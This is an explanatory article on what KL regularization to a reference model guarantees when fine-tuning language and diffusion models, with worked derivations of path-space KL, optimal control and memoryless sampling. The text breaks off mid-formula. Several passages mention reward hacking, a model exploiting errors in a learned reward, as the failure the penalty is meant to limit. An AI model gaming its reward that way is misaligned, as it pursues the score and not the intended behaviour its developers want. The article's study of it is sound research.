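# What KL regularization to a reference model guarantees about a fine-tuned generative model

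## What is the KL penalty, and what do people expect it to do?

KL regularization is a technique for training generative models, which produce text or images by sampling from a learned probability distribution. Developers first pretrain such a model to imitate a large collection of text or images. Many then fine-tune it with a reward, scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. KL regularization subtracts from that reward a penalty that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from what it was before fine-tuning. KL stands for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced the underlying measure in 1951.

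The usual text example is a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply people prefer. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. Where a program can check the answer, as with many math problems, developers often reward correct answers directly, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

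For images, the reward might be an aesthetic score from a classifier trained on human ratings. Diffusion models turn random noise into a picture through many small steps. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* that when these models are fine-tuned for the aesthetic score alone, their pictures score highly but stop looking realistic, and the models tend to produce the same few samples. They address this by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original.

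### Measuring the distance

The reference model, p, is the old model, frozen before fine-tuning starts. The fine-tuned model, q, is the model being trained. In chatbot work, the reference is usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions from example replies, rather than the raw pretrained network. It can also be an earlier checkpoint of the same reinforcement learning run, as Lambert notes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

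For any output x, the density ratio q(x)/p(x) is the number of times likelier the fine-tuned model makes that output. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over outputs of the fine-tuned model:

KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) · ln( q(x)/p(x) ).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a ratio of e, about 2.7. Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies, and fine-tuning shifts their probabilities like this:

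| Reply | p | q | q/p | ln(q/p) | q · ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.405 | −0.243 |
| Detailed | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.33 | 1.204 | 0.361 |
| Flattering | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 2.303 | 0.230 |

The last column adds up to 0.348 nats. Single terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Fine-tuning then maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is the penalty weight (some papers write α, λ or η). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as setting the penalty for moving away from the reference distribution. If the three replies have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the average reward rises from 0.11 under p to 0.50 under q, a gain of 0.39. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.348, so q scores slightly higher than p, but at β = 2 the penalty is 0.696 and q scores lower.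 The distribution that maximizes this objective is called the tilted distribution and is proportional to p(x)·exp(r(x)/β).

Nobody can sum over every possible chatbot reply, so developers estimate the KL divergence from samples. The fine-tuned model generates a reply, and both models assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in it. The difference between the two log-probabilities, added up over the reply, is a one-sample estimate of the divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the standard setup, in which the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the reply, while the penalty applies to every token.

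### Why the direction matters

KL(q||p) differs from KL(p||q) because it averages over the fine-tuned model's outputs, so each output is weighted by its probability under q. If fine-tuning removes the detailed reply from the reference in the table and shares its 9% between the other two in proportion, the divergence is −ln 0.91, or 0.094 nats. If it instead raises a reply from a probability of one in a million to 9%, shrinking everything else in proportion, it again moves nine percentage points, but the divergence is 0.94 nats, ten times as much. If the reference gives a reply probability zero, any positive probability under q makes the divergence infinite.

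Swapping the arguments reverses the prices. KL(p||q) is infinite for the deleted reply and only 0.094 nats for the new one.

The usual penalty, KL(q||p), is therefore large when fine-tuning adds probability to outputs the reference almost never produced, and small when it takes probability away. If a model stops giving a kind of reply it used to give 1% of the time, the penalty is about 0.01 nats. Practitioners call KL(q||p) the reverse KL and KL(p||q) the forward KL. Lambert shows that ordinary supervised fine-tuning on example replies minimizes the forward KL from the data to the model, which pushes the model to cover everything in the data.

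### A price or a cap

The penalty weight, β, sets the penalty for each nat of divergence, but it does not by itself determine how far the model will diverge during training. A KL budget, κ, is an upper limit on KL(q||p) itself, whether developers impose it during training or measure the divergence afterward. The two are easy to confuse because early RLHF adjusted the penalty weight to reach a chosen KL. According to Lambert in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) set a target KL and used a feedback controller that raised β when divergence was too high and lowered it when divergence was too low, by at most 2% per update. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same KL, which made them comparable. Later practice went back to a small fixed β.

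With a fixed β, if the fine-tuned model does at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective, its KL is at most its gain in reward divided by β. For a reward between 0 and 1, this caps the KL at 25 nats when β = 0.04. When β = 0.001, the cap is 1,000 nats, which is too loose to be much of a constraint. Even with β = 0, the KL need not keep growing. Lambert shows the log of a run of OLMo 2 7B without any penalty, in which the KL to the reference rises and then fluctuates, and he calls the shape healthy.

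Values of β from different papers are also hard to compare, because not all papers compute the penalty the same way. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a report on a model for catalyst materials, averages the log-ratio over the tokens of a reply instead of summing it. A 500-token reply with a total log-ratio of 5 nats then enters the penalty as 0.01 instead of 5, so the same β penalizes the whole reply 500 times less.

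### What developers expect from it

Developers and textbooks most often justify the penalty by saying that the reward model is reliable only near its training data. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe the penalty's main purpose in RLHF as limiting the consequences of reward-model errors, then test whether it succeeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduces the penalty because a model that maximizes only the learned reward may exploit that reward's errors.

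Uehara and colleagues give a statistical reason for keeping the optimizer within the distribution of the rated examples. Developers fit a proxy reward to a finite set of these examples, typically drawn from the same distribution as the pretraining data or a similar one. Under mild conditions, the proxy's average squared error over that distribution shrinks as the number of examples grows, but no such result holds outside it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of loosening the penalty. One lowers β in stages while the reference stays fixed, and the other moves the trusted region by periodically replacing the reference with the current model. Both lead to the same optimum if every stage converges. Replacing the reference did better in the experiments, which the paper attributes to the penalty holding the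 model near the region where the reward model was found to be good in the previous stage.

Developers also expect the penalty to preserve the model's existing abilities and style. A reward for correct chemistry or polite replies carries little information about grammar, formatting or general knowledge, all of which the reference model already has. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists fluency, instruction-following and a sense of which responses are reasonable among the things the reference encodes. Lambert explains the intuition in terms of style, and his examples of optimization gone wrong include repeated text, sudden switches of language and floods of special characters. The *CatalyticMLLM* team added its penalty to prevent "language degradation, format drift, or 'exploitative outputs'", which covers both reasons. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*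 (2025) also gives both, stating that the aims are to prevent reward hacking and maintain linguistic competence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the danger of omitting the penalty as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training, because an objective with β = 0 does not refer to the base model.

People also expect the penalty to preserve variety. Uehara and colleagues want a fine-tuned generator to keep producing diverse samples, partly because biologists need many different protein candidates to test. With language models, people worry that training will narrow the range of replies before the model has found the good ones. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which describes a system that turns questions into database queries, measures this range as entropy, the spread of the model's choices. In a run without a penalty, entropy fell from about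 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and stayed low. A small penalty early in training slowed the fall, and accuracy kept improving well past the point where the other run had leveled off.

The most important expectation for safety is that a model kept close to a well-behaved reference will keep behaving well. If the reference refuses dangerous requests and admits uncertainty, a model a few nats away should mostly do the same. Developers state this less explicitly than the other two expectations, and it is perhaps best read as an extension of them, because refusing and admitting uncertainty are part of the reference's existing behavior. The closest explicit statement, which is about reliability, comes from *CARE-RFT* (2026), a paper on training models to reason. It credits the reverse KL penalty with preserving factuality and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is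 right.

### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

Lambert describes the KL penalty to a reference model as the most popular form of regularization for RLHF with a learned reward model, present in most implementations as of 2026. The penalty weights, written β, are small. The open-source training library open-instruct has a fixed β of 0.05. For verifiable rewards, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value and treats β = 1 as a stress test. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) goes down to 0.001 when training on school mathematics problems, and the *ReToolSQL* schedule starts at 0.005, drops to 0.001 after 40 steps and reaches zero after 80.

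Many recipes for training reasoning models and agents have no KL penalty to the reference model. Most of them build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples several replies to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The original GRPO includes the KL penalty, but *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) leaves it out and says that recent large open systems "have converged on omitting this term". According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, were also trained without a KL penalty or a reference model.

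The usual motive for removing the penalty is faster or larger gains. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large Chinese model, drops the term "to accelerate RL improvement". *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model, drops it to allow less restricted updates and reports that this led to neither over-optimization nor unstable training. According to *CARE-RFT*, the penalty can limit gains because the penalty on a token grows without bound as the reference's probability for that token approaches zero. Training can then hardly explore the unusual steps from which new reasoning strategies might come. In the paper's experiments, training without the penalty produced larger gains on the mathematics benchmark MATH than training with it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

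Developers sometimes leave out the penalty because of hardware limits, since it requires a second model in memory to score every reply. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a model for science and mathematics exams, omitted it because both models would not fit on the two H100 processors available.

The trade-off is different for agents, which work through long chains of tool calls. The final recipe in *Tmax* (2026), for agents that operate a computer's command line, sets β to zero. Lambert, who worked on it, reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward. In such runs, the more pressing problem is a mismatch between the model that generates the samples and the slightly different version that learns from them. Developers now often limit this mismatch directly by ignoring tokens on which the two versions disagree too much. This constrains each training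 step, but the model can still end up far from the reference after many steps. A KL term can also limit the mismatch, so some reported values of β are misleading. For example, *Target Policy Optimization* has a baseline with β = 0.04, but its KL term measures divergence from the recent snapshot that produced the samples, because those models train from scratch and have no separate reference.

Some developers also still use KL as the training goal itself, to bring a model close to models that have already been through reward training rather than to the pretrained model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains separate specialists with GRPO, then merges them by training one student model to minimize its KL divergence to more than ten of these teachers. GLM-5's training ends with a similar stage, meant to recover skills that earlier stages had weakened.

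Lambert attributes the overall shift to verifiable rewards being much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. That argument concerns the accuracy of the reward and leaves open what preserves the model's other behavior when β = 0.

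## How does fine-tuning a diffusion model become a control problem?

Developers can compute the probability of a chatbot's reply from its tokens, but they cannot compute the probability of a diffusion model's picture in the same way. Countless sequences of denoising steps can produce the same picture, and its probability is a total over all of them, which Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026) call intractable in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*. Each step has a simple distribution, however, so developers can compare the fine-tuned model with the reference step by step. Adding up the differences gives the path-space KL, the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole sampling trajectories. Finding the best way to change the steps, with this KL as a penalty, is a problem in stochastic control, the theory of steering random processes to optimize an objective.

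### The sampler as a differential equation

A diffusion sampler starts from an array of random numbers, X_0. One small update over a time step of length h is

X_{t+h} = X_t + f(t, X_t)·h + σ(t)·√h·Z,

where Z is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1. The drift f pushes the state toward something that looks like a picture, and σ sets how much new noise enters. When t reaches T, the state X_T is the output. As the steps become infinitely short, the updates turn into a stochastic differential equation:

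dX = f(t, X) dt + σ(t) dW.

W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over any interval of length h is Gaussian with variance h.

The drift comes from pretraining. Developers add increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to real pictures and train a network to estimate the score, the direction in which the log-density of noisy pictures rises fastest. The score gives them a drift that reverses the noising, turning noise into pictures. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two standard diffusion samplers, DDPM and DDIM, fit the equation above up to small errors from the step size. So does flow matching, a related method that many recent image generators use.

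They also show that one trained network supports many choices of σ. If σ rises and the drift changes to match, the half-finished pictures at each time keep the same distribution. At σ = 0 the sampler adds no noise after the start, so X_0 alone determines the picture. In theory, the choice of σ hardly matters for generating pictures, but Wang and Pang (2026) point out in *DiffusionRVGE* that a positive path-space KL penalty requires σ to be nonzero. The reason, derived below, is that the penalty for a change in drift is inversely proportional to σ².

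A one-dimensional example is enough to follow all of the mathematics. Let the output be a single number, and let the reference sampler start at X_0 = 0 and add only noise, dX = dW, from time 0 to time 1. Its output follows N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the reward be the output itself, r(x) = x, and let the penalty weight be β = 1/√2, about 0.71.

### Fine-tuning as a change of drift

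Fine-tuning adds a control, u, to the drift:

dX = (f(t, X) + u(t, X)) dt + σ(t) dW.

The control u can depend on the time and the current state. Developers usually train a modified copy of the reference network rather than a separate network for u, so u is the difference between the two networks' drifts at the same state. In *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024) treat the whole new score as the control and penalize its distance from the old one, which is equivalent. Other papers write the added drift as σu instead of u, which removes σ from their penalty formulas.

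Fine-tuning has to leave the noise level σ unchanged. The size of the fluctuations in a continuous path determines σ exactly, so two samplers with different noise levels never produce the same paths, and the KL divergence between them is infinite. With a finite number of steps, the divergence is finite but grows as the steps become smaller.

Fine-tuning may also change the distribution of the starting noise from μ to a new distribution ν. Uehara and colleagues, who set up this control problem for diffusion models, optimize both u and ν. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes optimizing ν as unusual for classical control problems, which fix the starting distribution in advance.

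 Domingo-Enrich and colleagues keep the starting distribution fixed, which biases the outputs unless the sampler's noise erases all memory of the start.

### The cost of a control

The path-space KL follows from a calculation for a single step. From the same state x, the reference draws its next state from a Gaussian with mean x + f·h and variance σ²h. The fine-tuned sampler draws from a Gaussian with the same variance and mean x + (f + u)·h. For two Gaussians with means m_q and m_p and a common variance s² in every coordinate, the log of the density ratio at a point y is

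ln( q(y)/p(y) ) = ( |y − m_p|² − |y − m_q|² ) / (2s²).

Averaged over points y drawn from q, the first square exceeds the second by exactly |m_q − m_p|². The KL divergence for one step is therefore

|m_q − m_p|² / (2s²).

The probability density of a path is the density of its starting point times the densities of its steps, so the logarithms add. If Q and P are the path distributions of the fine-tuned and reference samplers, then

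KL(Q||P) = KL(ν||μ) + Σ E_Q[ |m_q − m_p|² / (2s²) ],

where the sum runs over the steps and E_Q averages over paths of the fine-tuned sampler. Han and colleagues prove this for DDPM with a fixed starting distribution, where the first term is zero. The formula is exact for a sampler with finitely many steps, which is what developers run. To estimate it, they generate pictures with the fine-tuned model, evaluate both networks at every state along the way, and add up the squared differences.

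For short steps, the means differ by u·h and the variance is σ²h, so a step contributes |u|²h/(2σ²). As h shrinks to zero, the sum becomes an integral:

KL(Q||P) = KL(ν||μ) + ½ E_Q[ ∫ |u(t, X_t)|² / σ(t)² dt ],

with the integral running from 0 to T. Doubling the control quadruples its cost, and the same control costs more where the sampler adds little noise, because a small shift then stands out.

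Girsanov's theorem, a standard result on random processes with different drifts, gives the density ratio of each individual path as well as the average:

ln( dQ/dP ) = ln( ν(X_0)/μ(X_0) ) + ∫ (u/σ)·dW + ½ ∫ |u|²/σ² dt.

Here W is the noise that drives the fine-tuned sampler. The middle term is large when this noise pushes in the same direction as the control. According to *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026), this term vanishes from the KL because the noise has mean zero under the controlled process, which leaves the formula above. Lu (2026) gives the same derivation in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, likewise with the full KL between the starting distributions as a separate term.

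In the one-dimensional example, a constant control of √2 has a path KL of ½·2 = 1 nat. With ten steps of length 0.1, the means differ by 0.141 at each step and the variance is 0.1, so each step contributes 0.1 nats and the total is again 1. The log-ratio of a single path is √2·W_1 + 1, where W_1 is the total noise, so it can be far from the average of 1. If W_1 = 2, the path is about 46 times as likely under the fine-tuned sampler as under the reference, and if W_1 = −2, it is about one-sixth as likely.

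### Finding the best control

With the path KL as the penalty, the objective becomes

E_Q[ r(X_T) − (β/2) ∫ |u|²/σ² dt ] − β·KL(ν||μ).

In *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, Tang (2024) solves the problem rigorously in two stages. He first finds the best control from every possible starting point, then the best distribution of starting points.

The first stage uses a value function, v(t, x). This is the highest expected reward, minus the cost of the control still to come, that any control can achieve from state x at time t. At the end no cost remains, so v(T, x) = r(x). Earlier values follow by working backward. Over a short time h, a control u moves the state by u·h and so raises the expected value by u·∇v·h, where ∇v is the gradient of v with respect to the state. It costs β|u|²h/(2σ²). The difference is largest at

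u* = σ²∇v/β.

With this control, the value function satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

∂v/∂t + f·∇v + (σ²/2)Δv + (σ²/(2β))|∇v|² = 0.

The first three terms sum to the average rate at which v would change along the reference sampler (Δv is the sum of the second derivatives of v). The last term is the net gain from steering.

The squared gradient makes the equation nonlinear and hard to solve directly. It disappears if one works with H = exp(v/β) instead of v, because the second derivatives of the exponential produce a matching squared term. In *Is RL fine-tuning harder than regression?*, Mou (2025) credits Fleming with introducing this substitution to control theory in 1977. (The paper prints β/2 as the coefficient of the squared term, but substituting u* gives 1/(2β), as in Tang.) The new equation is linear:

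∂H/∂t + f·∇H + (σ²/2)ΔH = 0.

It means that H stays constant on average along the reference sampler. Its value at any state therefore equals its expected value at the end, where H = exp(r/β):

exp( v(t, x)/β ) = E_P[ exp( r(X_T)/β ) | X_t = x ].

This is the Feynman–Kac form of the value function. The right-hand side involves no control at all. In principle, one could take a half-finished picture x, let the pretrained model finish it many times, and average exp(r/β) over the results. Combining this with the formula for u* gives the optimal control:

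u*(t, x) = σ(t)² ∇ log E_P[ exp( r(X_T)/β ) | X_t = x ].

The control moves the half-finished picture toward states from which the reference model would more easily reach high rewards. When β is small, the exponential gives most of the weight to the finished pictures with the highest rewards, even if they are rare. When β is large, the control is close to (σ²/β) times the gradient of the ordinary expected reward. Lu shows that the control and this approximation agree only to first order in 1/β, and Tang says it is unclear how good the approximation is in general.

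The reward's own gradient, σ²∇r(X_t)/β, matches the optimal control only at the final time. Adding it at every step would be simpler, but Uehara and colleagues explain that this fails because the reward applies to finished pictures, and its gradient at a noisy intermediate state does not indicate where that state will lead.

In the one-dimensional example, the reference finishes from state x by adding Gaussian noise with variance 1 − t. Since r/β = √2·x, the average of the exponential is

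E_P[ exp(√2·X_1) | X_t = x ] = exp( √2·x + 1 − t ).

Its logarithm has gradient √2 everywhere, so the optimal control is the constant √2. The fine-tuned sampler is dX = √2 dt + dW, and its output has the distribution N(√2, 1). The average reward rises from 0 to 1.41. The penalty is the weight 0.71 times a KL divergence of 1 nat, which leaves an objective of 0.71. Bergmeister and colleagues prove more generally that the optimal control does not depend on the state when the reference outputs are Gaussian and the reward is linear. With real pictures and learned rewards, the optimal control does depend on the state, and developers train a network to approximate it.

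The second stage is shorter. The best starting distribution gives more weight to starting points with higher value:

ν*(x) ∝ μ(x)·exp( v(0, x)/β ).

In their February 2024 preprint, Uehara and colleagues write the objective with β/2 in front of both costs, which halves the KL between starting distributions. But they report the same optimal starting distribution as the one above. Halving that KL would have doubled the exponent, so the factor is probably a misprint that does not affect their theory.

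### How the optimal sampler reaches an output

With both choices at their optimum, Tang proves that the distribution over whole paths is

Q*(path) = P(path)·exp( r(X_T)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r(X_T)/β) under the reference. The final outputs therefore follow the tilted distribution. The factor that multiplies a path's probability depends only on where the path ends. All paths to the same picture become likelier or less likely by the same factor, and their probabilities relative to one another do not change.

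Fine-tuning to the optimum changes how often the model produces each picture, but not the distribution of paths the sampler takes to a given picture. This distribution is called a bridge, and Uehara and colleagues call the result bridge preservation. Bergmeister and colleagues also prove the converse for samplers whose starting noise is independent of the output. If a controlled sampler's outputs follow the tilted distribution and its bridges match the reference's, it is optimal.

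The one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong when only the outputs are right. Suppose the control is zero until time ½ and 2√2 afterward. The output distribution is again N(√2, 1), but the path KL is twice as large:

| Control | Output distribution | Path KL (nats) | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N(0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| √2 throughout | N(√2, 1) | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0, then 2√2 from t = ½ | N(√2, 1) | 2 | 0 |

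The late control also changes the bridges. Among reference paths that end at √2, the average position at time ½ is 0.71, halfway there, and the constant control leaves that average unchanged. The late control changes it to 0, because the sampler covers the whole distance in the second half. This sampler scores no better on the penalized objective than one without fine-tuning.

Bergmeister and colleagues use bridge preservation to reduce the compute needed for training. At the optimum, the noisy states that lead to a given picture have the same distribution as in pretraining, where developers add noise to the finished picture. The method therefore generates a picture with any fast sampler, scores it, adds noise by the pretraining formula, and trains on the result. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it matched the peak reward of an earlier method, Flow-GRPO, in up to 50 times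 fewer training steps. Because the method also leaves out a term that takes a lot of compute to estimate, its solution agrees with the KL optimum exactly for Gaussian references with linear rewards, and otherwise only to first order in the reward.

Uehara and colleagues also value bridge preservation because it keeps samples inside the support of the pretrained distribution, the set of outputs it can produce. Any fine-tuned sampler with a finite path KL also stays inside that support, even if its bridges change. Staying inside the support may restrict very little, because a sampler that has a bounded drift and adds Gaussian noise until the end gives every possible output positive density, including pictures that look like static.

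### Conditions and errors

The derivation of the path KL assumed that the noise term in Girsanov's formula averages to zero. Tang states when this is safe. It can fail for controls that become too large too often, and a sufficient condition for ruling this out, Novikov's condition, is that

E_Q[ exp( ½ ∫ |u|²/σ² dt ) ]

is finite. Any bounded control satisfies it if σ stays away from zero.

Z must also be finite, so the reward can't grow too fast. For example, if the reference output is N(0, 1) and the reward is x², Z is infinite for every β up to and including 2. The penalized objective then has no maximum, because more extreme samplers keep improving it. Bounded rewards avoid this problem.

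Tang proves a verification theorem for the optimal control. If the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation has a smooth solution that grows at most polynomially, and the control derived from it meets the conditions for Girsanov's theorem, then the solution is the value function and the control is optimal. Tang does not prove that such a solution exists for every pretrained model, and cites other work for conditions under which it does.

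A trained network only approximates u*. For samplers with the same starting distribution, Wang and Pang give the exact loss in the penalized objective:

(β/2) E_Q[ ∫ |u − u*|²/σ² dt ].

This is β times the path KL from the trained sampler to the optimal one. For the late control in the example it equals 0.71, the gap in the table. Tang bounds the error in the outputs themselves. If the starting distribution is exact and the root-mean-square error of the control is at most η at every time, then no event's probability differs from its value under the tilted distribution by more than

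(η/2)·√( ∫ dt/σ² ).

In the example, an error of 0.1 changes no probability by more than five percentage points. Wang and Pang average the error over the trained sampler's paths, while Tang averages it over the optimal sampler's paths. Developers cannot compute either average after training because they do not know u*. Wang and Pang also set β to zero in their image experiments, so those models have no tilted target distribution.

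Tang also asks whether another divergence could replace KL. KL's logarithm turns products into sums, so a penalty on whole paths splits into a penalty for each step. Other f-divergences, which average a different convex function of the density ratio, don't split this way. Tang instead keeps the KL penalty on paths and changes the reward, so that the distribution of optimal outputs has a different shape.

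## What does a bound on whole sampling paths say about the final output?

The path-space KL covers every intermediate state of the sampler, but people see only the final output. A bound on the path-space KL also bounds the output KL, but under common conditions it restricts the outputs no more than the same bound placed directly on the output KL would.

### From paths to outputs

Let x be the output at the end of a path. Each sampler's path distribution factors into the probability of the output and the probability of the path given that output:

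Q(path) = q(x)·Q(path | x) and P(path) = p(x)·P(path | x).

Dividing the two, taking the logarithm and averaging over Q gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(Q||P) = KL(q||p) + E_{x~q}[ KL( Q(·|x) || P(·|x) ) ].

The expectation on the right compares the bridges, the paths that the two samplers take to the same output. It cannot be negative, so KL(q||p) ≤ KL(Q||P). This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which discarding information never increases a KL divergence. Here, the discarded information is everything except the final state. If the path KL is at most κ, so is the output KL.

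In the earlier one-dimensional example, the late control had a path KL of 2 nats and an output KL of 1 nat, so the other nat came from changes to the bridges. The constant control didn't change the bridges, so its path KL equaled its output KL.

The inequality is a standard tool in proofs about how well diffusion models reproduce their training data. *Diffusion Flow Matching* (2026) applies it to continuous data, and *Discrete State Diffusion Models* (Srikanth, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) applies it to discrete data such as text. Both papers bound KL(data||model), the opposite direction from the fine-tuning penalty.

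### The smallest path KL for a given output

Many samplers produce the same output distribution q, and the chain rule identifies the one with the smallest path KL. It keeps the reference's bridges and changes only how often each output occurs:

Q(path) = P(path)·q(x)/p(x).

Its path KL is exactly KL(q||p). The reward r(x) = β·ln(q(x)/p(x)) makes exp(r/β) equal to q/p, so the tilted distribution is q, and the optimal control and starting distribution for this reward produce exactly these paths. A sampler with finitely many Gaussian steps can only approximate them.

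A bound of κ on the path KL allows every final distribution that a bound of κ on the output KL allows, provided that the starting distribution can change or doesn't need to. For example, if the output bound permits some increase in harmful pictures, the path bound permits it too.

In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to distinguish real pictures from the model's own and use its output to estimate the log-ratio reward, ln(q/p). They then fine-tune the model on that estimate with a path KL penalty. For the image model SiT, this reduced the FID, a standard distance between generated and real pictures, from 9.38 to 2.62. Their target was real data, but the method does not require the target to be good.

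### The bias from fixed starting noise

Developers usually keep drawing the starting noise from its original distribution. If the output depends on that noise, the penalized objective no longer leads to the tilted distribution. Suppose the reference draws X_0 from N(0, 1) and adds Brownian noise for one unit of time, so the output X_1 = X_0 + W_1 follows N(0, 2). With reward r(x) = x, the intended tilted distribution is N(2/β, 2).

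With the start fixed, a constant control u raises the average reward by u and has a path KL of u²/2. The objective u − βu²/2 is largest at u = 1/β, and no varying control does better. Training therefore produces N(1/β, 2), whose mean has shifted only half as far as intended.

| Sampler | Starting distribution | Control | Output | Output KL | Path KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum, start fixed | N(0, 1) | 1/β | N(1/β, 2) | 1/(4β²) | 1/(2β²) |
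| Optimum, start free | N(1/β, 1) | 1/β | N(2/β, 2) | 1/β² | 1/β² |
| Intended output, start fixed | N(0, 1) | 2/β | N(2/β, 2) | 1/β² | 2/β² |

Half of the output's variance comes from the starting noise, and fine-tuning cannot make favorable starts more common. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues derive the general form of this bias. In the notation used here, training multiplies the probability of each path by exp((r(X_1) − v(0, X_0))/β), where v is the value function. In the example, v(0, x) is x plus a constant, so the factor depends only on the path's displacement, X_1 − X_0.

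In this example, a path bound is stricter than an output bound. A budget of 1 nat on the output allows the mean to shift by 2, while the same budget on paths from a fixed start allows a shift of only 1.41. But the path bound also biases the target, since β no longer has its usual meaning.

### Memoryless sampling

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias by choosing the noise. If the final output is independent of X_0, every start has the same value, and the optimal sampler has no reason to prefer one over another. They call such sampling memoryless. For a common type of flow matching model, which mixes picture and noise in proportions t and 1 − t, the noise level they use is

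σ_m(t) = √( 2(1 − t)/t ).

The noise level is about 14 at t = 0.01, 1.4 at the midpoint and 0.14 at t = 0.99. Beyler and Bach (2026) explain in *Weighted Adjoint Matching* that this noise level works because it makes the sampler exactly reverse the process that adds noise to pictures in pretraining. That process ends in noise unrelated to the original picture, so the sampler's starting noise is also unrelated to the picture it produces.

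Adjoint Matching, a training method from Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, generates an image with memoryless noise and computes the gradient of the reward with respect to that image. It then carries this gradient backward along the stored path, using the derivatives of the reference drift. At each time, the control's target is the resulting gradient multiplied by σ²/β, and the network learns to match it by least squares.

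They also prove that σ_m is the only schedule that lets developers change the noise level after fine-tuning and still get the tilted distribution. A sampler with noise level σ multiplies the network's score estimate by (σ² + σ_m²)/2. The optimal control adds σ²∇v/β to the drift, so the network learns a score change of

2σ²/(σ² + σ_m²) · ∇v/β.

The score of noisy pictures from the tilted distribution differs from the reference's by exactly ∇v/β. The two agree only if σ = σ_m, a condition *Reward Score Matching* also derives.

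The large early noise can cause numerical blow-ups near t = 0. To prevent them, Tauberschmidt, Fellenz and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems*, reduce the noise by a constant factor and prove that sampling stays memoryless. They then generate all their reported results without noise. If they had halved the noise variance, for example, the network would have learned two-thirds of the score change that the noise-free sampler requires. The optimum would be exact for sampling with the reduced noise, but not for sampling without noise.

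The criticisms in papers from 2026 are mostly about computation. In *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026) say that memoryless simulation typically needs substantially more steps than noise-free sampling, and that Adjoint Matching must also store each path and run a backward pass through the network at every step. They replace the reference process with a simpler one and correct the reward to compensate. Their version has the same optimal path distribution and converged up to four times faster, although they do not guarantee convergence. Its control cost is measured against the simpler process, so it can't be read as a KL from the pretrained model.

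In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching* (2026), Guo, Sheng and colleagues drop the noise and compute the backward pass only for the last few steps. This shortened an update of FLUX.2-Klein, a four-billion-parameter generator, from 345 seconds to 32. They acknowledge that their method does not produce exactly the tilted distribution.

Beyler and Bach keep the memoryless noise but penalize early control more heavily than late control. They prove that this adds a KL penalty on the early part of the path. This penalty can target features that are settled early, which a limit on the total path KL cannot do. For example, if a picture's composition is settled by time t, the data-processing inequality applied to the path up to t bounds how much the mix of compositions can change. In their experiments on Gaussian mixtures and handwritten digits, the method kept a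 better balance between kinds of output at a given reward than Adjoint Matching did.

### Samplers without noise

The path KL is an upper bound on the output KL, but the bound is useless for the many image generators that add no noise after the start. If fine-tuning changes the drift along these generators' paths, the two models take different paths from the same starting point, and the path KL is infinite. The output KL can still be small. For example, shifting an N(0, 1) output by 0.1 gives an output KL of 0.005 nats.

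One can in principle compute the output density of a noise-free sampler, but Beltran-Velez and colleagues call these densities unreliable. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) instead penalizes the squared difference between the two models' velocities, averaged along the path. This penalty resembles the path KL without the division by σ², but it does not bound the output KL, which also depends on how strongly the added velocity squeezes neighboring outputs together.

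Suppose the reference output is N(0, 1), and fine-tuning moves each output a thousand times closer to the nearest multiple of 0.01. No output moves by more than 0.005, so half the average squared velocity is about four millionths. But the density near each multiple becomes about a thousand times higher, so the output KL is roughly ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

A limit on the velocity difference does guarantee something about smooth properties of the output. Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove that if two velocities differ by at most ε everywhere, the average of a reward r changes by at most

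ε·L_r·(e^{L_v} − 1)/L_v,

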